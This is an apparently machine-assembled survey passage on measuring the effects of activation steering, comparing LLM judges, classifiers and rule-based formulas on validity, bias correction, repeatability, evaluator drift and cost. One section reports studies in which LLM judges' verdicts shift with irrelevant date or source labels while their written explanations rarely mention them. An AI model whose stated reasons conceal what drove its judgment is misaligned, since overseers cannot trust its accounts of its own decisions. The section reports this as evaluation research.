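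*Beyond Correlation* (2025) warns that a single overall figure can hide basic differences between human and automatic labels. Suppose half the texts are clearly formal or informal, and the other half are so ambiguous that each person calls them formal 60% of the time. Suppose also that the automatic judge labels every ambiguous text formal.

| | Agreement between two people | Agreement between judge and person |
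|---|---|---|
| Clear texts | 96% | 86% |
| Ambiguous texts | 52% | 60% |
| All texts | 74% | 73% |

The judge makes many more mistakes than a person on clear texts, which have a right answer. Its overall agreement still looks as good as a person's because it always chooses the more popular label on ambiguous texts. Reporting agreement separately for clear and ambiguous texts would reveal this.

### Testing whether a judge can replace a person

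The alternative annotator test, which Calderon, Reichart and Dror introduced in 2025, gives a judge a pass or fail by comparing its labels with those of at least three human annotators. The researcher sets one annotator aside and checks, for each text, whether that person's label or the judge's is closer to the remaining annotators' labels. The researcher repeats this for every annotator, and the judge passes if it matches or beats at least half of them.

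The judge may trail a person by an allowance, ε, because it is cheaper. Suppose that on 100 texts the judge is closer to the other annotators 12 times, the person is closer 15 times, and they tie 73 times, which puts the judge 3 percentage points behind. With an allowance of 10 points, the judge is 7 points inside the limit. The standard error is about 5 points, so this result isn't significant and the judge doesn't pass against this person. With an allowance of 20 points, it passes easily. The researcher should therefore choose the allowance before seeing the data, and a steering paper should report it.

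A judge that passes the test can stand in for one annotator on texts like those in the sample. If 90% of the sample comes from the unsteered arm, the judge could pass while scoring steered text inaccurately, so a steering study needs a separate test for each arm.

### AxBench's check and its reuse

SteerScope, the evaluation suite from *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, scores 23 steering methods and baselines with AxBench-style judges. It relies on AxBench's human validation and has none of its own. According to the paper's appendix, Wu and colleagues had five people each rate 30 steered outputs from Gemma 2 9B, covering six methods. The correlation was 0.57 among the people and 0.58 between the judge and the people. The paper concludes that the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.

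That is a reasonable reading if both figures are averages over pairs of raters. If 0.58 is instead the judge's correlation with the average of all five people's ratings, the judge did worse than a person would, because one person's ratings should correlate at about 0.7 with the average of several others'. The appendix doesn't specify which it is.

Even on the favourable reading, roughly 40% of the variation in the judge's scores comes from something other than what the raters have in common. Individual ratings are noisy, so a perfect measure of what the raters share would have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.57}$, or 0.75, with any one of them. The judge's correlation of 0.58 therefore implies a correlation of about 0.77 with what they share, which accounts for about 60% of the variation in its scores.

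The sample is also small, so the correlation of 0.58 over 30 outputs has a 95% interval from about 0.28 to 0.78, though averaging over five raters narrows this a little. If all five raters rated the same outputs, each method had only about five outputs, far too few to tell whether the judge favours one method. The alternative annotator test would not help much, because with 30 outputs, an allowance of 10 points and ties on 70% of the texts, a judge exactly as good as a person would usually fail it.

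SteerScope uses the same judge model as AxBench, GPT-4o mini, and the same scale from 0 to 2, but it adds a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, and many methods that AxBench's check did not cover. Its rubric gives the top concept score when the concept is "clearly and effectively incorporated", while AxBench's requires more natural integration. It runs the judge at temperature 0, whereas Wu and colleagues used 1. It also scores responses to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts, and reports that steering usually damages relevance and fluency more in those languages than in English. Nobody has shown that the judge rates fluency equally well in all five languages.

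How much this matters depends on the size of the difference. These are some of the gains in concept score on the smaller model, for English prompts:

| Method | Gain in concept score |
|---|---|
| A-PSR (activation steering) | 1.312 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 1.078 |
| FLAS (activation steering) | 1.061 |
| Prompt steering | 0.957 |
| RePS (activation steering) | 0.919 |
| DiffMean (activation steering) | 0.314 |

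The full-point gap between A-PSR and DiffMean is almost certainly real, because only an extremely biased judge would produce it. But LoRA and FLAS are only 0.017 apart, and a tiny difference in how the judge treats their styles would reverse their order. SteerScope's confidence intervals cover the choice of concepts but not judging error, so they don't rule this out.

SteerScope found no activation steering method that expressed the concept better than prompting without causing more side effects. Scoring errors are less likely to overturn this conclusion than to change the order of methods with close scores. Seven of the eleven side-effect measures don't use an LLM judge, and the errors would have to hide a method that beats prompting on both concept expression and side effects. SteerScope also recalculated the comparison with a million random weightings of the side effects, and prompting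 nearly always kept its position unless a few measures had most of the weight. This tests the choice of weights, but it assumes that the scores are right.

SteerScope can therefore rely on AxBench's check when differences are large and measured on similar English text. It would need its own human labels for close rankings and for the results in other languages.

### Is agreement enough?

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers adopted LLM judges before properly establishing their validity. Early studies mostly relied on correlation with human ratings, which social scientists call convergent validity and treat as only one kind of evidence of validity. The table lists the seven kinds that Chehbouni and colleagues take from earlier work, with an example of each for a formality judge.

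| Kind of validity | Example for a formality judge |
|---|---|
| Face | The scores look plausible |
| Content | The rubric covers every relevant aspect of formality |
| Convergent | The scores match other measures of formality |
| Discriminant | The scores don't rise just because a text is longer or harder |
| Predictive | The scores predict something observable, such as which letters a law firm would send |
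| Hypothesis | Contracts score higher than text messages |
| Consequential | Using the scores has acceptable effects, such as not penalising a dialect |

Chehbouni and colleagues mainly object that the human ratings may not be valid either. Definitions of qualities like fluency differ from study to study, and annotators often get vague instructions. Their example is SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries. The original annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries side by side. One later paper asked its judge to score each summary alone from 1 to 3 under a new definition. Another described the lowest score as "disfluency", which usually refers to a speech problem. A third gave no definition. If a judge's scores correlate with the human ratings after these changes, it isn't clear what quality both are measuring.

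They also point to evidence that judges apply their own definition of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance. This fits what Alloula and colleagues found when they changed the definition of "unsafe".

One reply is that bad human labels are a problem for every evaluator. For example, doubts about human ratings of science summaries weaken the evidence that language models judge readability better than the Flesch-Kincaid grade formula, but they aren't evidence for the formula.

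For some properties, human opinion is what the researcher wants to measure. If the claim is that readers will find a text easier, ratings from the intended readers are direct evidence, and a judge that predicts those ratings well is valid for that claim. Such ratings are not direct evidence of formality in Heylighen and Dewaele's sense, because people asked about "formality" may well rate politeness instead.

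For properties such as correctness, researchers can test judges against objective labels instead of human opinions. *JudgeBench* does this on difficult tasks where crowd workers' preferences are a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

Agreement with human ratings can provide evidence of discriminant as well as convergent validity if researchers compare correlations across the judge's different scores. In *From Geometry to Behavior*, human ratings of analogy quality correlated about twice as strongly with the judge's analogy score as with its scores for fluency or instruction following. A judge that responded only to general quality would not show this difference.

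Chehbouni and colleagues are right that a single correlation is weak evidence, especially when the paper reporting it doesn't define the property. Their point supports further tests, and they ask for more rigorous evaluation rather than an end to using judges.

### Tests beyond agreement

A direct test of discriminant validity uses pairs of texts that differ in only one property. To test a formality judge, an editor could rewrite 100 texts to make them harder but no more formal, and another 100 to make them more formal but no harder. The judge's formality scores should change only for the second set. If they also rise for the first set, the average rise estimates how much difficulty alone inflates the formality score, and the researcher can compare it with any side effect on formality in the experiment. Such pairs are difficult to write, so other people should check that the edits changed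 only the intended property.

Another test makes edits that shouldn't affect the score. In a steering study, researchers can choose these edits based on how steering changed the text, rather than using generic ones such as padding. If steered replies tend to be cheerful and full of bullet points, researchers can add the same cheerfulness and bullet points to unsteered replies while keeping the target property constant. Any change in the average score estimates the differential error. This doesn't require a human score for each text, but someone has to confirm that the target property stayed the same.

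Some texts have no single right label. If six out of ten people call a reply a refusal, the majority label hides their disagreement. Researchers can learn more by comparing the share of people who chose "refusal" with the probability the judge assigns to that label, or with the share of "refusal" verdicts over several runs. A judge that assigns 0.6 to such replies matches people better than one that assigns 1.0, although both match the majority. Researchers can also recalculate the steering effect with each annotator's labels. If steering raises refusals by 12 points under one annotator's labels and by 2 under another's, the result depends on how refusal is defined, and a more accurate judge won't resolve the difference.

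### Correcting a measured rate

If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra can remove the bias from its measured rate. Rearranging the earlier formula for the measured rate $m$ gives an estimate of the true rate, $\hat p$, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

$$\hat p = \frac{m + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

For example, if a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80 labels 60% of the outputs as refusals, the corrected rate is 0.40/0.70, or 57.1%. The raw rate is too high because the false alarms outnumber the misses. At a true rate of 66.7%, the two kinds of error would cancel, and above that the raw rate would be too low.

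The formula can give impossible results. If the same judge flagged only 15% of the outputs, the corrected rate would be −7%. A judge with a specificity of 0.80 should flag at least 20% of any large sample, so a negative rate usually means that the specificity is wrong for these outputs.

In practice, sensitivity and specificity are estimates from human labels and add their own uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes it. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the squared standard error is

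$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{\dfrac{m(1-m)}{n} + (1-\hat p)^2\,\dfrac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{n_0} + \hat p^2\,\dfrac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{n_1}}{(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of outputs the judge scored, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the numbers of negatives and positives that people labelled. Suppose the judge scored 1,000 outputs, and people labelled 100 negatives and 100 positives. The interval around the corrected 57.1% is then about 8 points in each direction. (With the adjustments, it runs from 49.0% to 65.5%.) A researcher who ignored the judge's errors would report 60%, plus or minus 3.

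Scoring more outputs with the judge can narrow the interval only so far, because it shrinks only the first term. With a million outputs, the interval would still extend 6.8 points either way. Reducing that to 5 points would take about 370 human labels. Lee and colleagues give an example where about 200 labels bring the total width below 10 points, though their formula seems to require about 200 of each kind. Their example is also an easy case, because the corrected rate is 0 and the interval can't extend below that.

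Lee and colleagues also suggest first labelling a small pilot sample, of perhaps ten positives and ten negatives, to decide which kind to label more of. For a rare property, most of the labels should go to negatives. With the example judge and 5% of outputs toxic, the best ratio is about 25 negatives for each positive, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

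Prediction-powered inference starts from the human labels and uses the judge to make them more precise. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the judge scores both that sample and many other outputs. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \bar y + \lambda\,(m_{\text{other}} - m_{\text{sample}})$$

where $\bar y$ is the rate according to people, and $m_{\text{sample}}$ and $m_{\text{other}}$ are the judge's rates in the labelled sample and in the other outputs. In the original version, $\lambda$ is 1. If people find 55% refusals in the sample, and the judge finds 58% there and 60% in the other outputs, the estimate is 55 + (60 − 58) = 57%. The judge's 2-point difference suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly too few refusals. A constant error in the judge's rates cancels out.

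A later version, PPI++, chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. This $\lambda$ is close to 1 for an excellent judge and close to 0 for a useless one, in which case the estimate is just the human rate. The table compares the approaches for the judge in the earlier example, with 200 human labels and 1,000 other outputs per arm and similar rates in both arms.

| Method | 95% interval for one arm | 95% interval for the difference between arms |
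|---|---|---|
| Raw judge rate, ignoring its errors | ±3.0 points | ±4.3 points |
| Human labels only | ±6.9 | ±9.7 |
| Correction formula | ±8.1 | ±11.4 |
| PPI++ | ±5.2 | ±7.4 |

The raw rate's interval is centered on the wrong value, even though it is the narrowest. The correction formula does worse here than the 200 human labels alone, because it uses those labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. PPI++ also uses them to measure the refusal rate directly. Its advantage over human labels alone is modest with this judge and would be larger with a more accurate one.

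The correction formula has an advantage when the human labels come from different outputs than the ones being measured. Suppose people label only unsteered outputs, 40% of which are refusals. The judge labels 48% as refusals, which is 8 points too high. After steering, 60% are refusals and the judge labels 62% as refusals, which is only 2 points too high. Prediction-powered inference with $\lambda = 1$ would still subtract 8 points and give 54%. The correction formula gives the correct 60%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both arms. Lee and colleagues prove that the formula stays unbiased under such shifts if the judge's errors depend only on the true label.

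### When correction misleads

Steering can easily violate that condition. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (James Fiedler, May 2026) examines what happens when researchers estimate a judge's error rates on one model and use them to correct results for another. It summarises the judge's quality as $J = \text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1$, the denominator of the correction formula.

With shared error rates, the corrected difference between two arms is simply

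$$\hat p_1 - \hat p_0 = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{J}$$

A shared correction can therefore make the raw difference larger, but it can't change the sign of that difference unless it pushes a rate below 0 or above 100%. If the judge's errors have made a real improvement look like a decline, the correction will make the decline look bigger.

A difference in the judge's accuracy between steered and unsteered outputs can also exaggerate a real effect. If the true rate rises from 70% to 75% and the judge is more accurate on the steered outputs, the measured rise can be larger than 5 percentage points.

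| | Unsteered | Steered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 70% | 75% | 5 points |
| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | 0.65 | 0.80 | |
| Judge's $J$ | 0.30 | 0.60 | |
| Measured rate | 56% | 65% | 9 points |
| Corrected with the unsteered arm's error rates | 70% | 100% | 30 points |
| Corrected with each arm's own error rates | 70% | 75% | 5 points |

The raw difference is nearly twice the true one, but the shared correction makes it six times the true one. Fiedler's most extreme simulations use the same true difference and the same two values of $J$, and the shared correction was again more biased than the raw scores. Separate corrections removed much of the bias, but their results varied a lot because dividing by a small $J$ also magnifies random error. PPI++ with human labels for each model was the most dependable method, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference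 about as often as they should.

Real judges can have $J$ values this low. Fiedler had two judges grade answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge.

| Subject | Judge | $J$ on Gemma's answers | $J$ on Qwen's answers | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |
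| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |

Mistral Large was barely better than guessing on Gemma's biology answers. Biology also produced the worst failure: a shared correction gave a clearly negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. These judges are weaker than the best current models, and marking exam answers is a different task from recognising a refusal, where $J$ is often above 0.8. These problems would be much smaller with a strong judge whose error rates are stable.

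Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model, with an interval, before trusting a corrected comparison. If the interval for the difference in $J$ includes zero, that isn't enough to justify using the same error rates for both arms, because a small sample will almost always produce such an interval. With the judge from the earlier examples and 100 positives and 100 negatives in each arm, the interval extends about 14 points on either side of the estimated difference. A real difference of 10 points could easily go undetected, and it would distort the corrected effect. Checking whether one set of error rates fits both arms also requires human labels from both, which cancels much of the reduction in labeling that sharing was meant to provide.

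## Auditability, repeatability, cost, and using both kinds together

Chang and colleagues chose rules partly because rules are auditable, which can mean that a researcher can read the scoring rule, trace a single score to its causes, or rerun the measurement years later and get the same number. Human labels validate one version of an evaluator and provide little evidence about its scores once that version changes.

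| | Reading the rule | Tracing one score | Rerunning it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Yes, apart from any learned tagger | Recount the words | Yes, with the same software versions |
| Open-weight classifier | Weights are public but unreadable as a rule | Edit the text and rescore it | Yes, with saved weights and software |
| Hosted LLM judge | Only the prompt is readable | Edit and rescore, though repeat runs can differ | Only until the provider changes or retires the model |

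Anyone with the text of the filler-word rewrite, for example, can trace its lower formality score to particular adverbs and interjections. With a classifier, the researcher has to experiment, for instance by deleting a word. If that lowers a toxicity score from 0.8 to 0.2, the word was mostly responsible. Some classifiers, such as the linear probes in AxBench, make this easier by taking a text's score from its highest-scoring token. The researcher then knows which token determined the score, but not why it scored highly.

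The prompt is the only readable part of an LLM judge, and the judge might not apply the rule written in it. When Alloula and colleagues changed the definition of "unsafe" in the prompt, far fewer verdicts changed than should have.

### Whether a judge's explanation explains its score

An LLM judge can write out its reasons, which makes a score easier to trace if those are its real reasons. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are. They had six judges choose the better of two responses and briefly justify the choice. Each response carried a made-up label, such as "old (1950)" or "new (2025)", and the researchers then swapped the labels without changing the texts. They used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories.

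The table gives results for five of the judges. "Shift" is how much more often, in percentage points, the judge picked the first response when it was labeled "new" than when it was labeled "old". "Mention" is the share of explanations that mentioned the date.

| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Mention | Stories: shift | Mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
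| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

The sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had a shift of 71 points on the stories and never mentioned the date. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date on the factual questions, but it still changed their verdicts. Labels about the source of a response (expert, human, LLM or unknown) also changed the verdicts, and almost no explanation mentioned them. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind, found no mentions.

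These judges are old, and the prompt asked for a concise reason, which left little room to mention dates. Researchers also rarely attach such labels to steered text. But a cheerful tone could also influence a judge without appearing in its explanation. Explanations can help researchers spot clear mistakes, such as a misread sentence, but an explanation that doesn't mention tone is no evidence that tone had no effect. To find out, the researcher would have to change the tone and rescore the text.

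Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to tie the explanation more closely to the score. Their judge first writes notes on each of two summaries, under headings such as accuracy and fluency, and cites passages from the source document. It cannot edit the notes afterwards and must base its scores on them alone. This procedure made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to false labels. It should also make the scores easier to audit, because a researcher can edit a note and see whether the score changes. The notes could still be biased if a label influenced which evidence the judge picked.

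### Variation at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, hosted judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same text, probably because of rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6.

Providers batch many users' requests together, and fast software chooses the order of additions to suit the size of the calculation. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the resulting differences in the last digit can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely. The rest of the judge's answer may then differ. The software can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), but users don't control which batch their request joins. Fixing the random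 seed doesn't help, since the seed only affects sampling.

How often verdicts flip on repeated runs depends on the judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which used just 29 questions, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the share of verdicts that flipped from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on larger benchmarks, always at temperature 0. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped only 0.13% of its verdicts on one benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro about 5%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 5% and 10%. Ayyagari suspects batching and similar causes but did not isolate them.

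Most of this noise averages out. Rerunning Gemini never changed which models were in its top group, although rerunning the Sonnet judges changed their top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs. Switching judges made a bigger difference. On one benchmark, Gemini and the Sonnet judges put 18% to 29% of the model pairs in opposite orders.

In a steering experiment of reasonable size, random variation between a judge's runs is a minor problem. Suppose each arm has 1,000 outputs and two runs of the judge disagree on 5% of them. If the flips are random, they add a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points to the measured effect, while ordinary sampling adds about 2.2 points when half of the outputs have the property. For graded scores, the noise that remains at temperature 0 can be even smaller. Bohacek and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.07 at temperature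 0, compared with 1.01 at temperature 1.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes specialised software that removes the variation completely, giving outputs identical to the last bit however the requests are batched. Researchers who run an open-weight judge themselves can install such software, but users of a hosted judge depend on the provider to do so. A frozen classifier is subject to the same rounding, but it produces a single probability instead of a long text, so its label can flip only if that probability is almost exactly at the threshold.

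### What happened to Perspective API

A provider's model update can distort results more than rounding does, because it can move thousands of scores in the same direction. The best-documented case is Perspective API, the toxicity classifier that Welbl and colleagues used to measure their detoxified models. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and has offered it for free. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it.

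Jigsaw announced only some of the classifier's retrainings and gave users no version numbers to select. It published model cards and part of the architecture, but did not document who had labelled the training data or how. The classifier scored only the first 501 characters of a text, or about 85 words, and Hartmann and colleagues say this limit is missing from the published documentation. A researcher steering a model that writes long answers could have unknowingly measured the toxicity of only the opening paragraphs.

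Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect of the updates by rescoring old texts. RealToxicityPrompts, a widely used set of about 100,000 text fragments, contained 21,744 toxic prompts according to its published 2020 scores. In February 2023, the classifier rated only 11,676 prompts in the set as toxic, a drop of 46% (the paper reports 49%).

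The updates also affected comparisons. HELM, a benchmark that had tested 37 models by then, kept each model's toxicity score from the day it was tested. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the outputs, 13 models got a different score and 24 changed rank, including an OpenAI model that moved from 35th to 23rd. The toxicity score of UDDIA, a detoxification method, dropped from the published 33.2% to 23.6% within months, though its outputs had not changed. An equally good new method would have looked almost 10 points better than UDDIA's published result.

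The comparisons went wrong because they mixed scores from different versions of the classifier, even though the retraining may well have made it more accurate. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend rescoring older outputs whenever a paper compares them with new ones. Scoring both arms of a steering experiment with the same version removes this problem, but not errors that differ between the arms for other reasons.

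According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay active until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not offer direct help with migration. After that, researchers will not be able to use Perspective to rescore old texts or score new steered outputs. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which researchers will still be able to use to compare a new classifier with Perspective on those texts.

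Other hosted evaluators carry the same risk. OpenAI offers a free moderation classifier under the name "omni-moderation-latest", and Hartmann and colleagues point out that the model behind this name may change. Fine-tuning a hosted judge does not remove the risk, since OpenAI's *Pricing* states that fine-tuned models remain available only until the company retires their base model. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, but the older one disappeared from the platform during the study.

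### Software versions and rule-based scores

Rule-based scores can also drift. If a new release of a tagger relabeled 2% of a text's words from nouns to verbs, the formality score would fall by 2 points. A new tokenizer could change a word count, and a new sentence splitter could change a reading grade.

The difference is that researchers can usually reinstall the old version if the paper names it. Hartmann and colleagues cite lm-evaluation-harness, a popular open-source program for running benchmarks, as a good example. Each of its tests has a version number, which contributors raise whenever a change breaks comparability with earlier results.

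A steering paper should give the software or model version of every evaluator it uses and the date of scoring. Releasing the outputs is even more useful, because other researchers can then score them with newer evaluators. Released outputs also make drift in an evaluator easy to detect. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest regularly rescoring a fixed set of texts. If the scores change, the evaluator has changed.

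### What it costs to score 100,000 outputs

Suppose that each output has about 300 tokens, or 225 words. A judge reads each output along with perhaps 500 tokens of instructions and rubric, and writes 100 tokens of explanation and rating. Scoring 100,000 outputs then takes 80 million input tokens and 10 million output tokens. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, so the job costs $8 + $5 = $13. Batch processing, which returns the results later, halves this to $6.50.

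A formula costs even less. A program that tags 10,000 words per second would need about 38 minutes for all the outputs, which would cost about 3 cents at $0.05 an hour, Anthropic's rate for running code on its servers beyond a free allowance. A small classifier that scores 100 texts per second would take 17 minutes and cost 56 cents on a graphics processor rented at $2 an hour.

Validation costs far more. If two people each label 200 outputs from each arm, at one minute per label and $30 an hour, the labels cost $400. The processing speeds, the price of the graphics processor and the cost of labelling are assumptions, so the table is only a rough guide.

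| Evaluator | Scoring 100,000 outputs | Scoring plus human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | $0.03 | $400 |
| Local classifier | $0.56 | $401 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (batch) | $6.50 | $407 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (batch) | $260 | $660 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (batch) | $520 | $920 |

With human labels included, the formula, the classifier and the cheapest judge cost almost the same. The formula saves much money only when it needs no human labels, for example when a claim is about word count rather than readers' judgments of the text. Someone who claims that steering made a text easier to read needs human ratings whichever evaluator they use.

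Using an older judge model no longer saves money. GPT-4o mini, the judge in AxBench, would cost $9 at OpenAI's batch prices, more than the much newer Haiku 5.5 would. Comparability with earlier papers is a better reason to use GPT-4o mini than price.

The estimates depend on how the prompt is designed. Scoring three qualities in separate calls triples the cost. If Opus 5.5 wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning for each output instead of 100, its batch cost would rise from $260 to $1,160. Prices also change quickly. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Sol now costs over 20% less*, lists an 80% cut on July 30, 2026 for GPT-5.6 Luna, which would have reduced the standard price of this job from $140 to $28.

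Cost matters more in reinforcement learning, where the evaluator may have to score millions of outputs and batch processing is too slow. Under the same assumptions, scoring 10 million outputs costs about $3 with the formula, $1,300 with Haiku 5.5 and $52,000 with Opus 5.5.

### Rules first, then a judge

Sending the judge only the outputs that a rule cannot settle saves money. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for steering methods, does this when testing whether a model can solve mathematical problems with shorter reasoning. A program marks the model's final answer as right if it exactly matches the correct one and wrong if it is missing, and an LLM judge decides whether any other answer is equivalent to the correct one. If only a fifth of 100,000 outputs needed the judge, the batch cost with Opus 5.5 would be $52 instead of $260.

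Crayton, whose scorer for invented entities also combined rules with a judge, gives the formula for the resulting error:

$$b = q\,e_J + (1-q)\,e_R$$

Here $b$ is the error in one arm's measured rate, and $q$ is the share of that arm's outputs sent to the judge. $e_J$ and $e_R$ are the net errors of the judge and the rules on the outputs they handle, counting false positives as positive and false negatives as negative.

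Suppose a researcher measures refusals this way. The judge overestimates the refusal rate by 10 points on the outputs it receives, and the rules underestimate it by 2 points. Steering makes the model's wording less direct, so the rules settle fewer cases.

| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that go to the judge | 20% | 60% |
| Judge's part of the error | +2.0 points | +6.0 points |
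| Rules' part of the error | −1.6 points | −0.8 points |
| Error in the measured rate | +0.4 points | +5.2 points |

The measured effect is 4.8 points too high, even though the judge and the rules are exactly as accurate in one arm as in the other. When the two error rates stay the same, the bias is

$$b_1 - b_0 = (q_1 - q_0)(e_J - e_R)$$

which here is 0.4 × 12 = 4.8. It disappears if the shares are equal, or if the judge and the rules have the same net error.

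In practice, the errors will probably change along with the shares, because the unclear outputs in a steered arm may be of a different kind. Papers that use a combined scorer should therefore report the share of outputs sent to the judge in each arm. That share was 48% overall in Crayton's sample of difficult responses, which was chosen to include many unclear ones.

If the shares differ, the thorough solution is to collect human labels for each route in each arm, but this takes many labels. Crayton estimates that detecting a 10-point difference between two arms' false-positive rates, when the rates are around 20% to 30%, takes 292 true negatives per arm. A quicker check is to have the judge score every output and see whether the measured effect changes. With a cheap judge this costs a few dollars, which removes much of the reason for using a combined scorer. Combining the two is more worthwhile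 when the judge is expensive or the rule is almost never wrong on the cases it settles.

### Rules for the property, a judge for coherence

Cai and colleagues combine the two kinds differently when they test whether steering can make a model follow a constraint that the prompt does not mention. The constraints are writing in lowercase, writing a single sentence, avoiding commas, ending with a question, and ending with "Hope this helps!" A program checks the constraint, and an LLM judge checks whether the response is coherent and answers the user.

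Each check covers a weakness of the other. A broken response that repeats one word forever contains no commas, so it would pass the program's check, but a judge would reject it. The program counts commas perfectly, so the judge doesn't have to. Because the program measures the target property, the judge's overall impression of the text can't inflate that score. Chang and colleagues divided the work similarly, using a judge to screen out invalid rewrites and formulas to score the rest.

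The judge could still favour one arm. If it treated lowercase text as sloppy, for instance, successfully steered responses would fail the coherence check. But the gap Cai and colleagues found between prompting and steering is so wide that judge error is unlikely to explain much of it. When they put the constraint in the prompt, 90% to 96% of the responses succeeded, depending on the model, and those responses had to meet the same constraints. The best methods that change the model's activations reached only 28% to 39%. Reporting the two checks separately makes such comparisons more informative, since a low combined rate may mean either that the responses broke the constraint or that they met it but were incoherent.

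### Programs that a language model writes

A language model can also write the evaluator instead of acting as one. A researcher might give it 200 labelled responses and ask for a program that detects refusals, then use that program unchanged on both arms. Cai and colleagues mention a related system, GuardAgent, which turns safety requirements into executable checks on what an AI agent does. Randomness in the language model affects which program it writes, but not the scores the program later gives. The program needs as little compute to run as a phrase list. People can also read it, although a program with hundreds of special cases may be hard to follow.

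The program can still make the same kinds of mistakes as any other rule. Suppose that most helpful answers in the 200 examples contain numbered steps, and the program treats their absence as a sign of refusal. It may work well on similar responses, but if steering makes the model write in plain paragraphs, the program will label more of them as refusals. The researcher should therefore test it on labelled outputs from both arms that the language model did not see. They should also stop changing it before the main experiment, because fixing only mistakes found in the steered outputs would make it more accurate for that arm than for the other.

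When a property is too complex for a readable program to measure, a researcher can train a small classifier on a judge's scores and keep it. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, training models of under a billion parameters on about 540,000 texts that GPT-4.1 had rated from 1 to 5 for informativeness, clarity, plausibility and faithfulness. Anyone can download the models, so their scores will remain repeatable after GPT-4.1 is no longer available.

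A model trained this way tends to learn the judge's errors. Alam and colleagues checked GPT-4.1's ratings against human ones and report an agreement of 0.90, where 1 is perfect. But their index compares the disagreement between raters with the largest disagreement possible on the scale, so two raters who picked only 4s and 5s at random would also score above 0.9. Since the human ratings in their benchmark average 4.33, the figure is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 can tell a good text from a slightly worse one.
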